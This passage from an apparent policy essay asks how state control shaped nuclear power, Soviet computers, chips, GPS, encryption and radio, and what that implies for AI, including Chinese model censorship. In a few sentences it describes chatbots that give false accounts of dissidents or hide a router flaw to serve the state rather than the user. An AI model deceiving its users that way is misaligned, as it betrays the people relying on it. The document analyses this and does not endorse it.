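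Outside politics, the products also do most of what users ask. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models' responses to a broad set of social questions from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of them in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between OpenAI's GPT-5 at 1.2% and GPT-4.1 at 3.9%. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics, such as freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals, so someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will rarely notice them.

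Foreign customers matter too. DeepSeek's app topped the American download charts in early 2025, and several Chinese companies publish open-weight models that foreign businesses can build on, though these still lag the best American models. Users abroad can easily choose another supplier, and programmers who dislike a model's politics can retrain it, as Perplexity did. Others may pass on a model's restrictions without noticing them. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen.

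A government that saw its country's AI models mainly as weapons would be unlikely to let rivals download them. China's government might still welcome open releases for strategic reasons, since they make other countries less dependent on American companies. If foreign customers want models that the US government can't cut off, Chinese developers can serve their own government's interests by meeting that demand.

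### A restricted product or a directed one?

On one reading, Chinese companies decide what consumer AI products to build and compete to sell them, but the state requires the products to avoid certain political subjects. On the other, the state directs AI as a strategic industry and allows consumer sales because they pay for research and spread the technology.

The first reading explains trained behaviour best. The state rules out some answers, and what customers want determines most of the rest. But the state's influence is sometimes more than a limit. A chatbot that gives a false account of a dissident, or won't help with a lawful petition, works against its user for the state's benefit, like the assistant in the earlier example that hides a flaw in a router. If regulation caused that behaviour, the state has replaced the customer as the system's target on a narrow range of subjects.

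In Chinese AI systems, the government's rules outrank the user's request on sensitive subjects, and a filter may enforce them even after the model has answered. The government applied similar rules to websites and social media long before great powers began competing over AI. These rules protect the Communist Party from organized opposition at home, so they are poor evidence that rivalry with the United States would make a government take over AI.

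The second reading explains capabilities better, but only partly. That rivalry directly causes the pressure over chips and travel, which affects how much computing power developers have and how quickly they can train models. But there is little public evidence that officials choose which skills a model learns. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI across industry, science and public services, which gives developers a reason to build general models that businesses will use.

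Both readings help explain who can use the models. The filing system determines which chatbots the Chinese public can use, and it fits the first reading because its purpose is political control of what people read. Any secret access for the army or intelligence services would fit the second. The law leaves plenty of room for such access, since the 2023 measures cover only services offered to the public, but the public record doesn't show how much exists.

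The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" and expects Beijing to prefer it to nationalization. Officials can already influence companies through licences, computing power, government purchases and partnerships with state-owned firms, and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make the companies worth controlling. According to the article, that preference could change if, for example, war broke out over Taiwan, a leading lab resisted official guidance, or an American breakthrough left China dependent on companies whose incentives didn't match the state's. Even then, it expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions to companies. Foreign observers might not see those changes until they affected the models that Chinese companies release.

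## What did state control do to nuclear power and to Soviet computing?

Much of what governments ask of AI developers is secret, but statutes, archives and declassified intelligence reports show how states controlled older technologies. In the United States, nuclear power grew out of a weapons programme and was at first a state monopoly. In the Soviet Union, the state owned the whole computer industry, and makers of military equipment had a strong claim on its best components. Civilians in both countries eventually used what the state had developed, so we can ask how far security needs shaped it.

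### From the Manhattan Project to a state monopoly

In September 1942, amid fears that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, the US Army set up the organization behind the Manhattan Project. The project pooled scientists, universities and companies under military secrecy (Di Nucci, 2019, *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*). Much of their work went into nuclear reactors, which split atoms in a controlled chain reaction. This releases heat and can also turn uranium into plutonium for bombs, which is what the army wanted. The big wartime reactors ran at low temperatures, and their heat was only a nuisance (Touran, 2020, *Nuclear Reactor Development History*). Generating electricity would require fuel and materials that could withstand much higher temperatures.

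After World War II, scientists protested against a bill that would have kept the military in charge of atomic energy, and Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) instead. Private companies gained little from this, because the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for government control of the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). An early draft had called for officials to release nuclear information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The final law made information about atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power secret from the moment it existed, even if a private engineer had come up with it. An electricity company therefore couldn't own a reactor or its fuel, and couldn't learn how to build one without the government's permission.

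Weapons dominated the AEC's early work, and the Navy's submarine program gained engineers from one project to generate electricity and the reactor from another. The first project was the Daniels Pile, a planned gas-cooled power reactor. After its cancellation, a team of its engineers moved to the Navy's submarine reactor. The second was a sodium-cooled reactor that General Electric was developing for the AEC, originally in the hope that it would be the world's first economic civilian power reactor. In April 1950 it became a submarine prototype instead, according to Touran, partly because relations with the Soviet Union were worsening and partly because the civilian goal had proved harder than expected.

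According to Di Nucci, about 70% of reactor development programmes were under military control around 1955. Some of this work had little to offer civilians. The US government spent more than ten years and a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft, then gave up early in Kennedy's presidency because long-range missiles had removed the need for nuclear-powered bombers.

### What private companies could do after 1954

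In 1954 Congress declared that atomic energy was "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes", and allowed companies to own and operate reactors. But the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* required the government to own all the special nuclear material used as fuel, so a company with its own reactor still depended on the Atomic Energy Commission to fuel it. Congress didn't allow private ownership of the fuel until 1964, when the government still owned the plants that enriched uranium for reactors.

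Officials had also chosen the design of the first large civilian plant before the 1954 law passed. President Eisenhower had stopped funding a troubled reactor for aircraft carriers, and in 1953 the AEC and its supervising committee in Congress agreed to adapt its design for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. They thought this would speed up nuclear power at home and abroad, according to a history quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*. They wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and catch up with Britain, so they chose the design closest to ready, which the Navy had already paid to develop.

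Shippingport worked, but it cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. Electricity companies were still reluctant to order reactors.

### Did the Navy choose the civilian reactor?

Shippingport used ordinary water, which engineers call light water to distinguish it from the rarer heavy water. The water cools the reactor and slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting atoms, but it also absorbs some of the neutrons. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains that a light-water reactor therefore needs a fairly small core and enriched uranium, which contains more of the kind of atom that splits easily.

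The Navy wanted a submarine propulsion plant with the minimum weight and volume, as Hildebrandt (2021) notes, and it could get enriched uranium from the government. An electricity company has far more room on land and cares mainly about cost.

The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water reactors, though considered inferior to other designs, dominate the civilian market largely because the Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily. He attributed this to lock-in, in which a technology that improves with use can extend an early lead until rivals can't catch up, even rivals that would have been better with the same experience.

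An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that the first light-water reactor costs 120 and the first gas-cooled reactor costs 100, and that each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of a reactor by 10%. The nth reactor of either type then costs

first cost × n^(−0.152).

If neither design has a head start, the first buyer picks gas cooling, which then stays ahead. But if the Navy has already paid for 16 light-water reactors, the next one costs about 78, so an electricity company will prefer it to a gas-cooled one at 100. Gas cooling would catch up after about five sales, but no single company has a reason to pay extra for the first. Once there are 100 light-water reactors, catching up would take about 30 sales.

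The history broadly fits. Di Nucci, drawing partly on Cowan, reports that researchers were studying roughly 100 kinds of reactor when an international conference met in Geneva in 1955, and that only 12 were serious candidates by the second conference. The Navy's first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, sailed in 1955 with a light-water reactor. By 1962 the Navy had 26 nuclear submarines operating and 30 under construction. Westinghouse, which built the Nautilus's reactor, and General Electric came to dominate civilian sales, so the main suppliers had gained much of their expertise through work the Navy paid for. In 1962 the congressional committee also set aside $20 million in subsidies for large light-water reactors.

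The success of light-water reactors wasn't obvious in advance, either. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, which endorses Cowan's account.

### Was light water really worse?

Cowan's claim that light water was inferior is harder to defend than his claim that it had a head start. The government also paid for alternatives. The AEC's 1954 five-year plan included a sodium-cooled reactor, a breeder reactor, a liquid-fuel reactor and two light-water reactors, and electricity companies later proposed a similar variety. Many of the alternatives went badly. According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, sodium leaked and caught fire, radiation made steel brittle, and plants often had to close for repairs.

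Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, at first preferred sodium as a coolant because it allowed quieter pumps and higher efficiency. He put General Electric's sodium-cooled reactor in the Navy's second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, but it leaked. The Navy had also tried a light-water reactor at sea, which worked better, and it eventually put one in the Seawolf instead.

Civilian buyers also had a good early experience with light-water reactors. Ten New England companies paid the whole construction cost of a plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, which reached full power in January 1961. Touran reports that the plant cost 23% less than projected.

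Light water may have been the most practical reactor design, but the record would look much the same if it had prevailed through lock-in. The builders at Rowe could use years of naval work on pumps, valves and welding. Engineers might have fixed the leaks in sodium-cooled reactors if they had put as much effort into them.

Britain offers a partial comparison, because its civilian programme grew out of a different military need. Its first large nuclear power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 with gas-cooled reactors that made plutonium for weapons as well as electricity. Britain kept to gas cooling, and in 1965 chose an advanced version of its own design. *Why British nuclear flopped* recounts that by 1972 the head of the state electricity company was calling that choice "an economic catastrophe", though the article attributes only part of Britain's difficulties to reactor design. Military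 needs seem to have influenced which design each country started with, but Britain's experience gives little reason to think that American consumers would have been better off with gas-cooled reactors.

New reactors may provide better evidence. Breakthrough Journal reports that Kairos and TerraPower are building reactors in the United States that don't use light water. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public electricity supplier, projects that TerraPower's reactor will cost about two-thirds as much as the AP1000, a large light-water model. The essay favours the newer designs, and the projection hasn't been tested against a finished plant. Even if the projection is right, it will be hard to tell how much of the saving was possible in the 1960s and how much depends on fifty years of progress in materials and computing.

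### Was there a consumer product to displace?

One could object that nuclear power had no consumer product for the state to displace. Households want cheap, reliable electricity rather than reactors, and in 1942 they were already buying it from other kinds of power station.

The objection holds for the war years, because the Manhattan Project didn't take a product off the market, and without it civilian reactors might have arrived much later. It is weaker for the years after the war, when companies had begun to say what they wanted from reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Reactor Technology, 1950-1953 (Part 1)* reports that companies studying the question in the early 1950s thought heavy water had the best economic prospects. They expected light water to offer a "considerable advantage" if enriched uranium became available, because heavy water made up 40% of the plant's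 cost.

Companies' choice between the two designs thus depended on which fuel the government would release, and the Navy had already paid to develop the light-water design. So their later purchases of light-water reactors are poor evidence of what they would have chosen in an open market.

Until 1954, the American state made nearly all the decisions about what to research, which features to build into a reactor (the nearest equivalent of trained behaviour) and who could use one. These are the first three of the four decisions. The fourth, how to handle conflicting instructions, arose at plants like Calder Hall. Producing plutonium for weapons requires removing the fuel early, while producing cheap electricity requires leaving it in longer. The British government owned Calder Hall and could put weapons first.

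After 1954, American electricity companies could run their own reactors within limits set by the Atomic Energy Commission. The state gave up its monopoly on building reactors after about twelve years, but the Navy's preferred type was still the standard decades later. A period of security-first development can therefore affect a civilian product long after it ends. AI has so far developed in the opposite order, with commercial models before military ones.

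### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

Soviet engineers had designed many computers of their own by the 1960s, mostly for scientific and engineering calculations. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), a then-secret assessment, these machines handled numbers well but were less suited to the mix of words and numbers in economic records. Different models generally couldn't run each other's programs. Even two machines of the same model were rarely identical, so users had to write much of their own software and couldn't easily share it.

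Soviet planners wanted a family of general-purpose computers to process economic data. The American company IBM already made one, the System/360, whose small and large models could run the same programs. The Soviet programme to copy it became known as Ryad, meaning "row" or "series".

Sources disagree about when the state decided to copy IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet scientific official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, a leading Soviet computer institute examined the IBM series in a 1966 report on the planned computer family, and a directive in February 1967 put a design bureau in charge of the project. A thesis by Cappiello emphasizes a 1967 resolution by the Communist Party's Central Committee. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the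 Soviet Union signed an agreement with five Eastern European countries to develop the machines together.

Some Soviet specialists strongly opposed copying IBM because they found it degrading. Supporters of copying hoped to save the cost of a new design and use IBM's large library of software. The CIA later thought, in *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), that they cared even more about avoiding risk by using a design that had already succeeded.

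None of these reasons for copying IBM was specifically military. The Soviet armed forces also used Ryad computers, but the series was the country's first major attempt to build a family of machines for economic data processing. The decision is therefore weak evidence that security interests displaced civilian ones. If anything, the Soviet state was trying to give civilian organizations a more useful product than its own industry had provided.

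The decision did override some users' preferences. The Eastern European governments already had computer programmes suited to their own needs, and several had licences to make Western-style computers that weren't compatible with Ryad. The CIA says they joined reluctantly, and that the commitment to buy Ryads was especially troublesome for those with licences.

### What civilian users received

The 1973 assessment compares the two countries' industries:

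| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Digital computers produced in 1972 | About 1,300 | More than 20,000 |
| Digital computers in use | About 8,500 | More than 100,000 |
| Running time before a failure, for data-processing machines | 20 hours on average (Minsk-32) | Several hundred hours |
| Price of a medium-sized model | $1.24 million (ES-1030, part of the Ryad series) | About $250,000 (IBM 360-40) |

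The comparison is rough because these are estimates by a rival's intelligence service and the Soviet price uses the official exchange rate. But *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, also judged the Ryad machines backward by Western and Japanese standards, though it considered the project important.

A senior Soviet planner said the country would make 12,000 to 15,000 new-generation computers between 1971 and 1975. The CIA expected only a few hundred Ryads in 1975. Soviet factories planned to fill part of the gap by tripling output of the obsolete Minsk-32 to 900 a year. The Soviet bloc eventually installed more than 15,000 Ryads, according to *RYAD*, a forum post and therefore a weak source.

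It is hard to tell from purchases what Soviet civilians wanted. Neither Soviet nor American households could buy personal computers when Ryad began, so the civilian users were factories, banks and other organizations. Soviet organizations had little freedom to choose their suppliers, so their purchases reveal less about what they wanted than an American company's would.

Some Soviet organizations managed to buy computers abroad. In 1975 the airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers, at about $5 million each, to handle reservations on international flights. Time magazine reported that Aeroflot's domestic reservations remained without computers. The Kama truck plant, one of the largest Soviet industrial projects, apparently chose IBM. These buyers were privileged, but their choices suggest that they valued reliability and support enough to pay for them in foreign currency.

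Ordinary users probably cared more about price. An ES-1030 cost nearly three times as much as a Minsk-32 and needed more highly skilled staff, so the CIA expected "buyer resistance" from smaller organizations that found the old machine adequate.

### Military priority or central planning?

Military demand did hurt the Ryad computer programme. The CIA listed a shortage of good chips among the causes of delay. Ryad had to share the limited supply with other high-priority users, including producers of military equipment.

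But the shortage would have existed without the military. The CIA estimated that 3,000 of the simpler Ryads would need 50 to 60 million chips a year, while the whole country made 30 to 40 million in 1972. Even if all of those chips had gone to Ryad, they would have been enough for only about 1,500 to 2,400 machines. The 3,000 computers also needed 10,000 magnetic disc units for storage, and Soviet factories made hardly any.

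The CIA mainly blamed a lack of effective direction and coordination. Ministries and institutes duplicated each other's research, and no known authority could make them work together. Soviet sources put the number of people working on Ryad across the bloc at 300,000, compared with about 172,000 in the entire American computer industry. Manufacturers also left users to solve software problems that an American company would have solved to win their business.

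The objection that Soviet computing results reflect central planning more than security is largely right. But it may understate the military's influence, because decades of military priority could have affected which components Soviet factories learned to make well. The CIA's figures for 1972 can't measure that effect.

American security policy also affected Soviet civilians. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a body called COCOM. This made it harder for the Soviet Union to buy chipmaking equipment. A good deal got through anyway, but Soviet factories couldn't buy a complete chip plant. A government can therefore frustrate consumers in a rival country without controlling any developer there.

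The Soviet state formally controlled all four decisions. Its ministries chose what to develop, approved the design and allocated the machines, and state organizations gave the computers their instructions. State aims had replaced consumer preferences, but those aims included running factories and planning the economy as well as preparing for war. State control of a technology therefore doesn't by itself show that security interests determine how it is developed and used.

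Soviet control did not produce an independent target for computing either, because the state copied IBM's System/360. IBM had designed the System/360 to sell to businesses, so the Soviet state also adopted many of the preferences of IBM's customers, several years late. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the gap in general-purpose computers had been about seven years in the mid-1970s. It expected the bloc to be using machines in the late 1980s comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a gap of roughly fifteen years.

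## Why did microchips, satellite navigation and encryption pass from state to commercial control?

The IBM computer that Soviet factories copied came from a commercial industry that began with military customers. Military agencies made up the whole American computer market in 1954, but by 1963 military and space agencies together made up less than half of it, according to *Economic Impact of Large Public Programs*, a study of NASA's effect on American industry. Civilian customers later became more important than the state in microchips, satellite navigation and encryption too, though the government gave up control of each for different reasons.

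### The first customers for integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one small piece of material. In the 1950s the American armed forces badly wanted smaller and more reliable electronics, and each service paid for its own approach. The Army alone spent $26 million on a scheme for stacking tiny modules, but none of these programmes produced the chip. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's part in the industry, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working chip in 1958 without government money, though he knew the armed forces were interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild then worked out how to manufacture chips in quantity.

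Private buyers were sceptical of microchips. IBM, the largest private customer for electronic components, decided against using them in its System/360 computers. Two government decisions created the market instead. In 1962 NASA chose microchips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

The usual figures for the government's microchip purchases come from the economist John Tilton, who estimated the first three years and calculated the rest from official data. Slomovic reproduces his series, and *Economic Impact of Large Public Programs* gives the prices.

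| Year | Total chip sales | Government purchases | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $31.00 |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $3.32 |
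| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The government bought more chips every year, and its spending grew almost thirtyfold. Its share fell because everyone else's spending grew faster still.

Private customers began buying chips as prices fell, and prices fell because manufacturers learned from making chips for the government. Companies in the industry estimated that the cost of a new component dropped by 20% to 30% each time they doubled the total number they had made. Dividing sales by price in the table gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output doubled between eleven and twelve times over the period, and the price fell by about 23% with each doubling, which fits the industry estimate. Missile and spacecraft programmes could pay $50 for a chip because reliability mattered more to them than cost, and their orders brought the price down to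 a level that makers of office equipment would pay.

The Navy's early spending lowered the cost of light-water reactors in much the same way. Military buyers also influenced the choice of material for chips. They wanted components that worked over a wider range of temperatures than germanium, then the usual material, allowed. They were a major source of demand for silicon, which overtook germanium in 1966. But silicon was also better suited to integrated circuits, so civilians probably lost nothing from the switch.

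The armed forces also made it harder for any one company, or the state itself, to control the industry. They bought from new and untried firms, which had 64% of the semiconductor market by 1957. They wanted a second company able to make each important component, so manufacturers had to share what they knew.

Slomovic considers whether the industry would have appeared anyway, perhaps a few years later, since telephone companies and computer makers had their own reasons to want better components. She thinks military and commercial demand influenced each other too much for anyone to know.

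### What the Pentagon did as a small customer

The government's share of all semiconductor sales, which include single transistors as well as chips, peaked at 48% in 1960 and had fallen to 6% by 1973. Over those years total sales grew more than sixfold, while the government's spending fell from $258 million to $201 million.

Manufacturers then had less reason to accept the military's demands. The Pentagon wanted chips that could withstand extremes of temperature and radiation, and it required elaborate proof of reliability. It also expected a company to keep supplying the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, which could be long after civilian customers had switched to better ones. In the 1970s companies designed their best chips for commercial buyers, and the chips in weapons fell further behind commercial ones.

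In 1979 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to catch up. By 1988 its cost had grown from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The programme produced advanced chips, but Slomovic found them in use in only one system, a fighter-bomber. The Pentagon wanted to spread the technology among defence contractors but restrict its commercial use so that the Soviet Union couldn't copy it. The companies wanted to sell the technology commercially and keep it from their rivals. Intel refused to take part, partly because of the security restrictions, and developed a comparable chip with its own money. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) concludes that the programme's main success was to make American chipmakers pay more attention to long-term research.

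Companies had worried about such restrictions from the start. Bell Laboratories, which invented the transistor in 1947, told the military about it only a week before the public announcement because it feared officials would classify it. Bell could wait this long because it had paid for the research itself.

The Pentagon later tried to secure its own supply of chips. In 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry programme, and it eventually gave IBM a ten-year contract as its only source of securely manufactured chips. IBM then sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced chips, and the programme could no longer guarantee the Pentagon access to them. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion to make advanced chips for it.

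The Department of Defense estimated in a budget document for 2015 that defence made up less than 0.1% of the world semiconductor market. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), leading chip companies no longer seek the Pentagon's business and sometimes avoid it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that the Pentagon become a "fast follower", adopting new commercial chips sooner than any other military.

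The state has recently recovered some influence through subsidies. When deciding how much to award for a new factory, the Commerce Department now considers whether the company will give the government shares, according to ExecutiveGov. But these subsidies mostly affect where companies make chips, and commercial customers still largely determine what the chips do.

### Why the government stopped degrading GPS

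The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), and the government still owns its satellites. A receiver times the radio signals from several satellites to work out its distance from each, then calculates its position from those distances. The satellites send one signal for everybody and a more precise one for the armed forces.

Until 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, a policy called Selective Availability. In the mid-1990s civilian users could find their position to within about 100 metres and military users to within 20, according to RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*. An error of 100 metres could put a ship on the wrong side of a narrow channel.

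Civilians got round the policy with differential GPS. Suppose the degraded signal makes a satellite seem 40 metres further away than it is. A ground station at a precisely surveyed point can calculate the true distance, detect the error and broadcast a correction. A nearby ship's measurement has almost the same error, so the ship subtracts 40 metres. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing from 2000, these corrections gave positions accurate to between one and seven metres. A civilian with the right equipment could therefore get a more accurate position than a soldier relying on the military signal alone.

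Other parts of the government were building some of these workarounds. The Coast Guard was setting up a network of correction stations for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was developing a system for aircraft. The National Academies pointed out that both would be more accurate than undegraded GPS, and that Russia's GLONASS satellites would roughly match it. They recommended turning the degradation off immediately and removing it after three years. An enemy with a correction receiver or Russian equipment could avoid most of the loss of accuracy, so the policy mainly inconvenienced people who had neither.

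The policy also gave foreign governments a reason not to depend on GPS. Lopez reported that a study ordered by Congress found the policy fed their doubts about whether the United States would keep providing the service. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Global Positioning System* that the United States risked losing the economic and diplomatic benefits of what it had already spent if it became an unreliable steward.

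Civilian demand was growing quickly. By 2000 more than four million GPS receivers were thought to be in use, and the briefing expected GPS-related sales to reach $8 billion that year and $16 billion in 2003. President Clinton had announced in 1996 that he intended to stop degrading the civilian signal within a decade, giving the armed forces time to prepare, according to the policy text published by SpaceNews. He ended the practice at midnight on 1 May 2000. Clinton (2000) said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

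It is hard to say how much of this was due to commercial pressure. Clinton also said that scientific advances had made it possible to give civilians better access while preserving national security, according to AFP's *Clinton Okays More Accurate GPS Service* (2000). The armed forces could by then deny the signal in a particular region, so they no longer needed to degrade it worldwide. They also kept their own encrypted signal. Companies control the receivers and the services that use them, but the state still controls the satellites. It lifted a restriction on civilian use after that restriction had become expensive and was doing little for security.

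### Export rules and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was largely confined to the National Security Agency, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1976 two researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes this as a challenge to the government's monopoly on codes.

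Americans could legally sell strong encryption to each other, but the government regulated its export as a weapon. By the mid-1990s companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tried a million a second would try them all in 13 days. With a 56-bit key the same machine would need almost 2,300 years.

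Export rules on encryption affected Americans too. Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that many companies didn't want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the one with weak encryption everywhere. Similarly, the Fable 5 order of 2026 set a rule about foreigners that also cut off American customers.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow. The government would provide a chip, named Clipper, that gave telephones strong encryption. Federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order.

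In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls the objections. Criminals had little reason to use encryption that the government had announced it could read, companies had little reason to pay for special chips when ordinary software would soon do the job, and users had to trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. The FBI believed that the government would have to make this kind of encryption compulsory so that criminals could not avoid it, according to documents described in EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*. But that would have meant banning products that law-abiding customers were already using.

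### Why key escrow failed

Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who had been involved, including former officials, industry figures and privacy campaigners. Most thought the decisive argument was about foreign sales. American software companies said that customers abroad would turn to foreign suppliers rather than buy products the US government could unlock. In 1993 an industry association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. Microsoft paid for much of the lobbying.

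The administration tried to win the companies over by offering, in October 1996, to let them export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to work on such products, though it isn't clear how many meant to deliver them. The plan also needed other governments to adopt similar systems, but in 1997 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission explicitly rejected it. The administration dropped the policy around that time.

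The interviews are good evidence of which argument persuaded officials but weaker evidence that the argument was true. Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer at the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had looked closely at whether foreigners would really refuse to buy. Only about a fifth of the people they approached agreed to talk, and some of those who did had reputations to defend. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the others and gave more weight to public anger about privacy and to the courts. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that the source code of an encryption program was speech protected by the First Amendment.

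In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption with keys of almost any length, without giving the government a way to decrypt the data. The rules followed in January 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

### Secret influence on encryption

Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013 showing that the NSA had kept seeking access by other means. Under a programme called Bullrun, it tried to influence the design of commercial products and international standards so that it could read the data they protected.

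The best-known example involves a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Outside researchers found a serious weakness in this generator in 2007. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos, which it didn't publish, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and had pushed for the generator to become a standard. Microsoft offered the generator as an option in some of its products. RSA, whose former chief executive Jim Bidzos had been a leading campaigner against key escrow, made it the default in a widely used software library.

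If the report is right, the NSA secretly made a commercial product work against its buyers, like the imaginary assistant that hides a flaw in a router. Customers had won the public argument over encryption but couldn't tell that some of what they bought was still unsafe. The NSA's success was narrow, because software companies still designed almost everything else about these products for their customers. Exposure of the NSA's role also gave those companies a stronger reason to show foreign buyers that they were independent of the US government.

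### When the Navy took over radio

The state was an early buyer, owner or source of expertise for chips, GPS and encryption. American radio, by contrast, had private owners from the start. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Wilson put private radio stations under the Navy's control. The Navy ran the stations it needed and shut down many others, including amateur stations. It also protected manufacturers from patent lawsuits so they could use each other's inventions to build better equipment.

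After the First World War, the Navy asked Congress to make its control of radio permanent. Congress refused, and private stations returned to their owners in 1920. By then naval officers had found another way to protect American interests. American Marconi, a British-controlled company that dominated commercial radio, wanted to buy General Electric's powerful new transmitters. The officers persuaded General Electric not to sell. In 1919 General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi and strictly limited foreign ownership.

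The Navy wanted RCA mainly for long-distance messages. But regular broadcasting began in 1920, and within a few years RCA was selling large numbers of radio sets to households. Helping to decide who owned the company had given officials little control over what it sold.

### What separates the cases

Five conditions may help explain why some technologies passed to commercial control and others didn't. The table compares these four cases with nuclear power and Soviet computing, and adds AI.

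| Technology | Civilian demand | Can the state lock up the key input? | Foreign suppliers | Secrecy | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1960s and 1970s | Larger than the state's by 1967 | No. Many firms knew how to make them. | Few at first | Low. Firms shared methods. | Very fast |
| GPS, 1990s | Millions of users | Yes, the satellites | Russia | Only the military signal | Fast for receivers and corrections |
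| Encryption, 1990s | Growing with the internet | No. Anyone could copy software. | Many | Broke down after 1976 | Fast |
| Radio, 1917 to 1920 | Small until broadcasting began | Partly, through stations and patents | Britain | Mostly in wartime | Fast |
| Nuclear power, 1946 to 1964 | For electricity, which other plants also supplied | Yes, the fuel | Britain and the Soviet Union | Very high until 1954 | Slow |
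| Soviet computing, 1960s and 1970s | Organizations with little choice of supplier | Yes. The state allocated components. | Western firms, limited by export controls | High in military industry | Slow |
| AI, 2026 | Nearly all developers' revenue | Chips partly, published models no | China, somewhat behind | Mostly company secrets | Very fast |

AI most resembles the chip industry in who buys it. Government agencies provide very little of Anthropic's revenue, so the Pentagon is already the kind of small customer that chipmakers learned to ignore. It can't steer AI research through ordinary purchases as it steered chip research in 1962.

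The input column is harder to fill in for AI, because a model depends on several inputs. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. A government that controlled those chips would have power over developers, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did through reactor fuel. But the US government would need foreign help, because most advanced chips are made abroad. It lacks a large enough secure supply even for its own armed forces, according to ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*. A finished model is more like encryption software, because anyone who has the parameters can copy them. A model that stays on the developer's servers resembles a GPS signal, which its provider can weaken or switch off remotely. GPS users could correct a degraded signal cheaply, but a customer with a weakened model can't repair it from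 outside and has to find another supplier.

Foreign suppliers give AI customers some protection from government restrictions, as GLONASS did for GPS users. Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 lag behind in hacking but can probably do a lot of ordinary work. If a government restricted only the most dangerous abilities, foreign suppliers might not undermine the policy for some time, but if it restricted general use, customers could quickly switch to foreign models.

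AI is closer in its secrecy to the technologies that passed to commercial control than to nuclear power. Developers keep their models' parameters and many of their methods secret, but mainly to protect their business, and researchers elsewhere publish a great deal. No law automatically makes private AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did for research on nuclear power.

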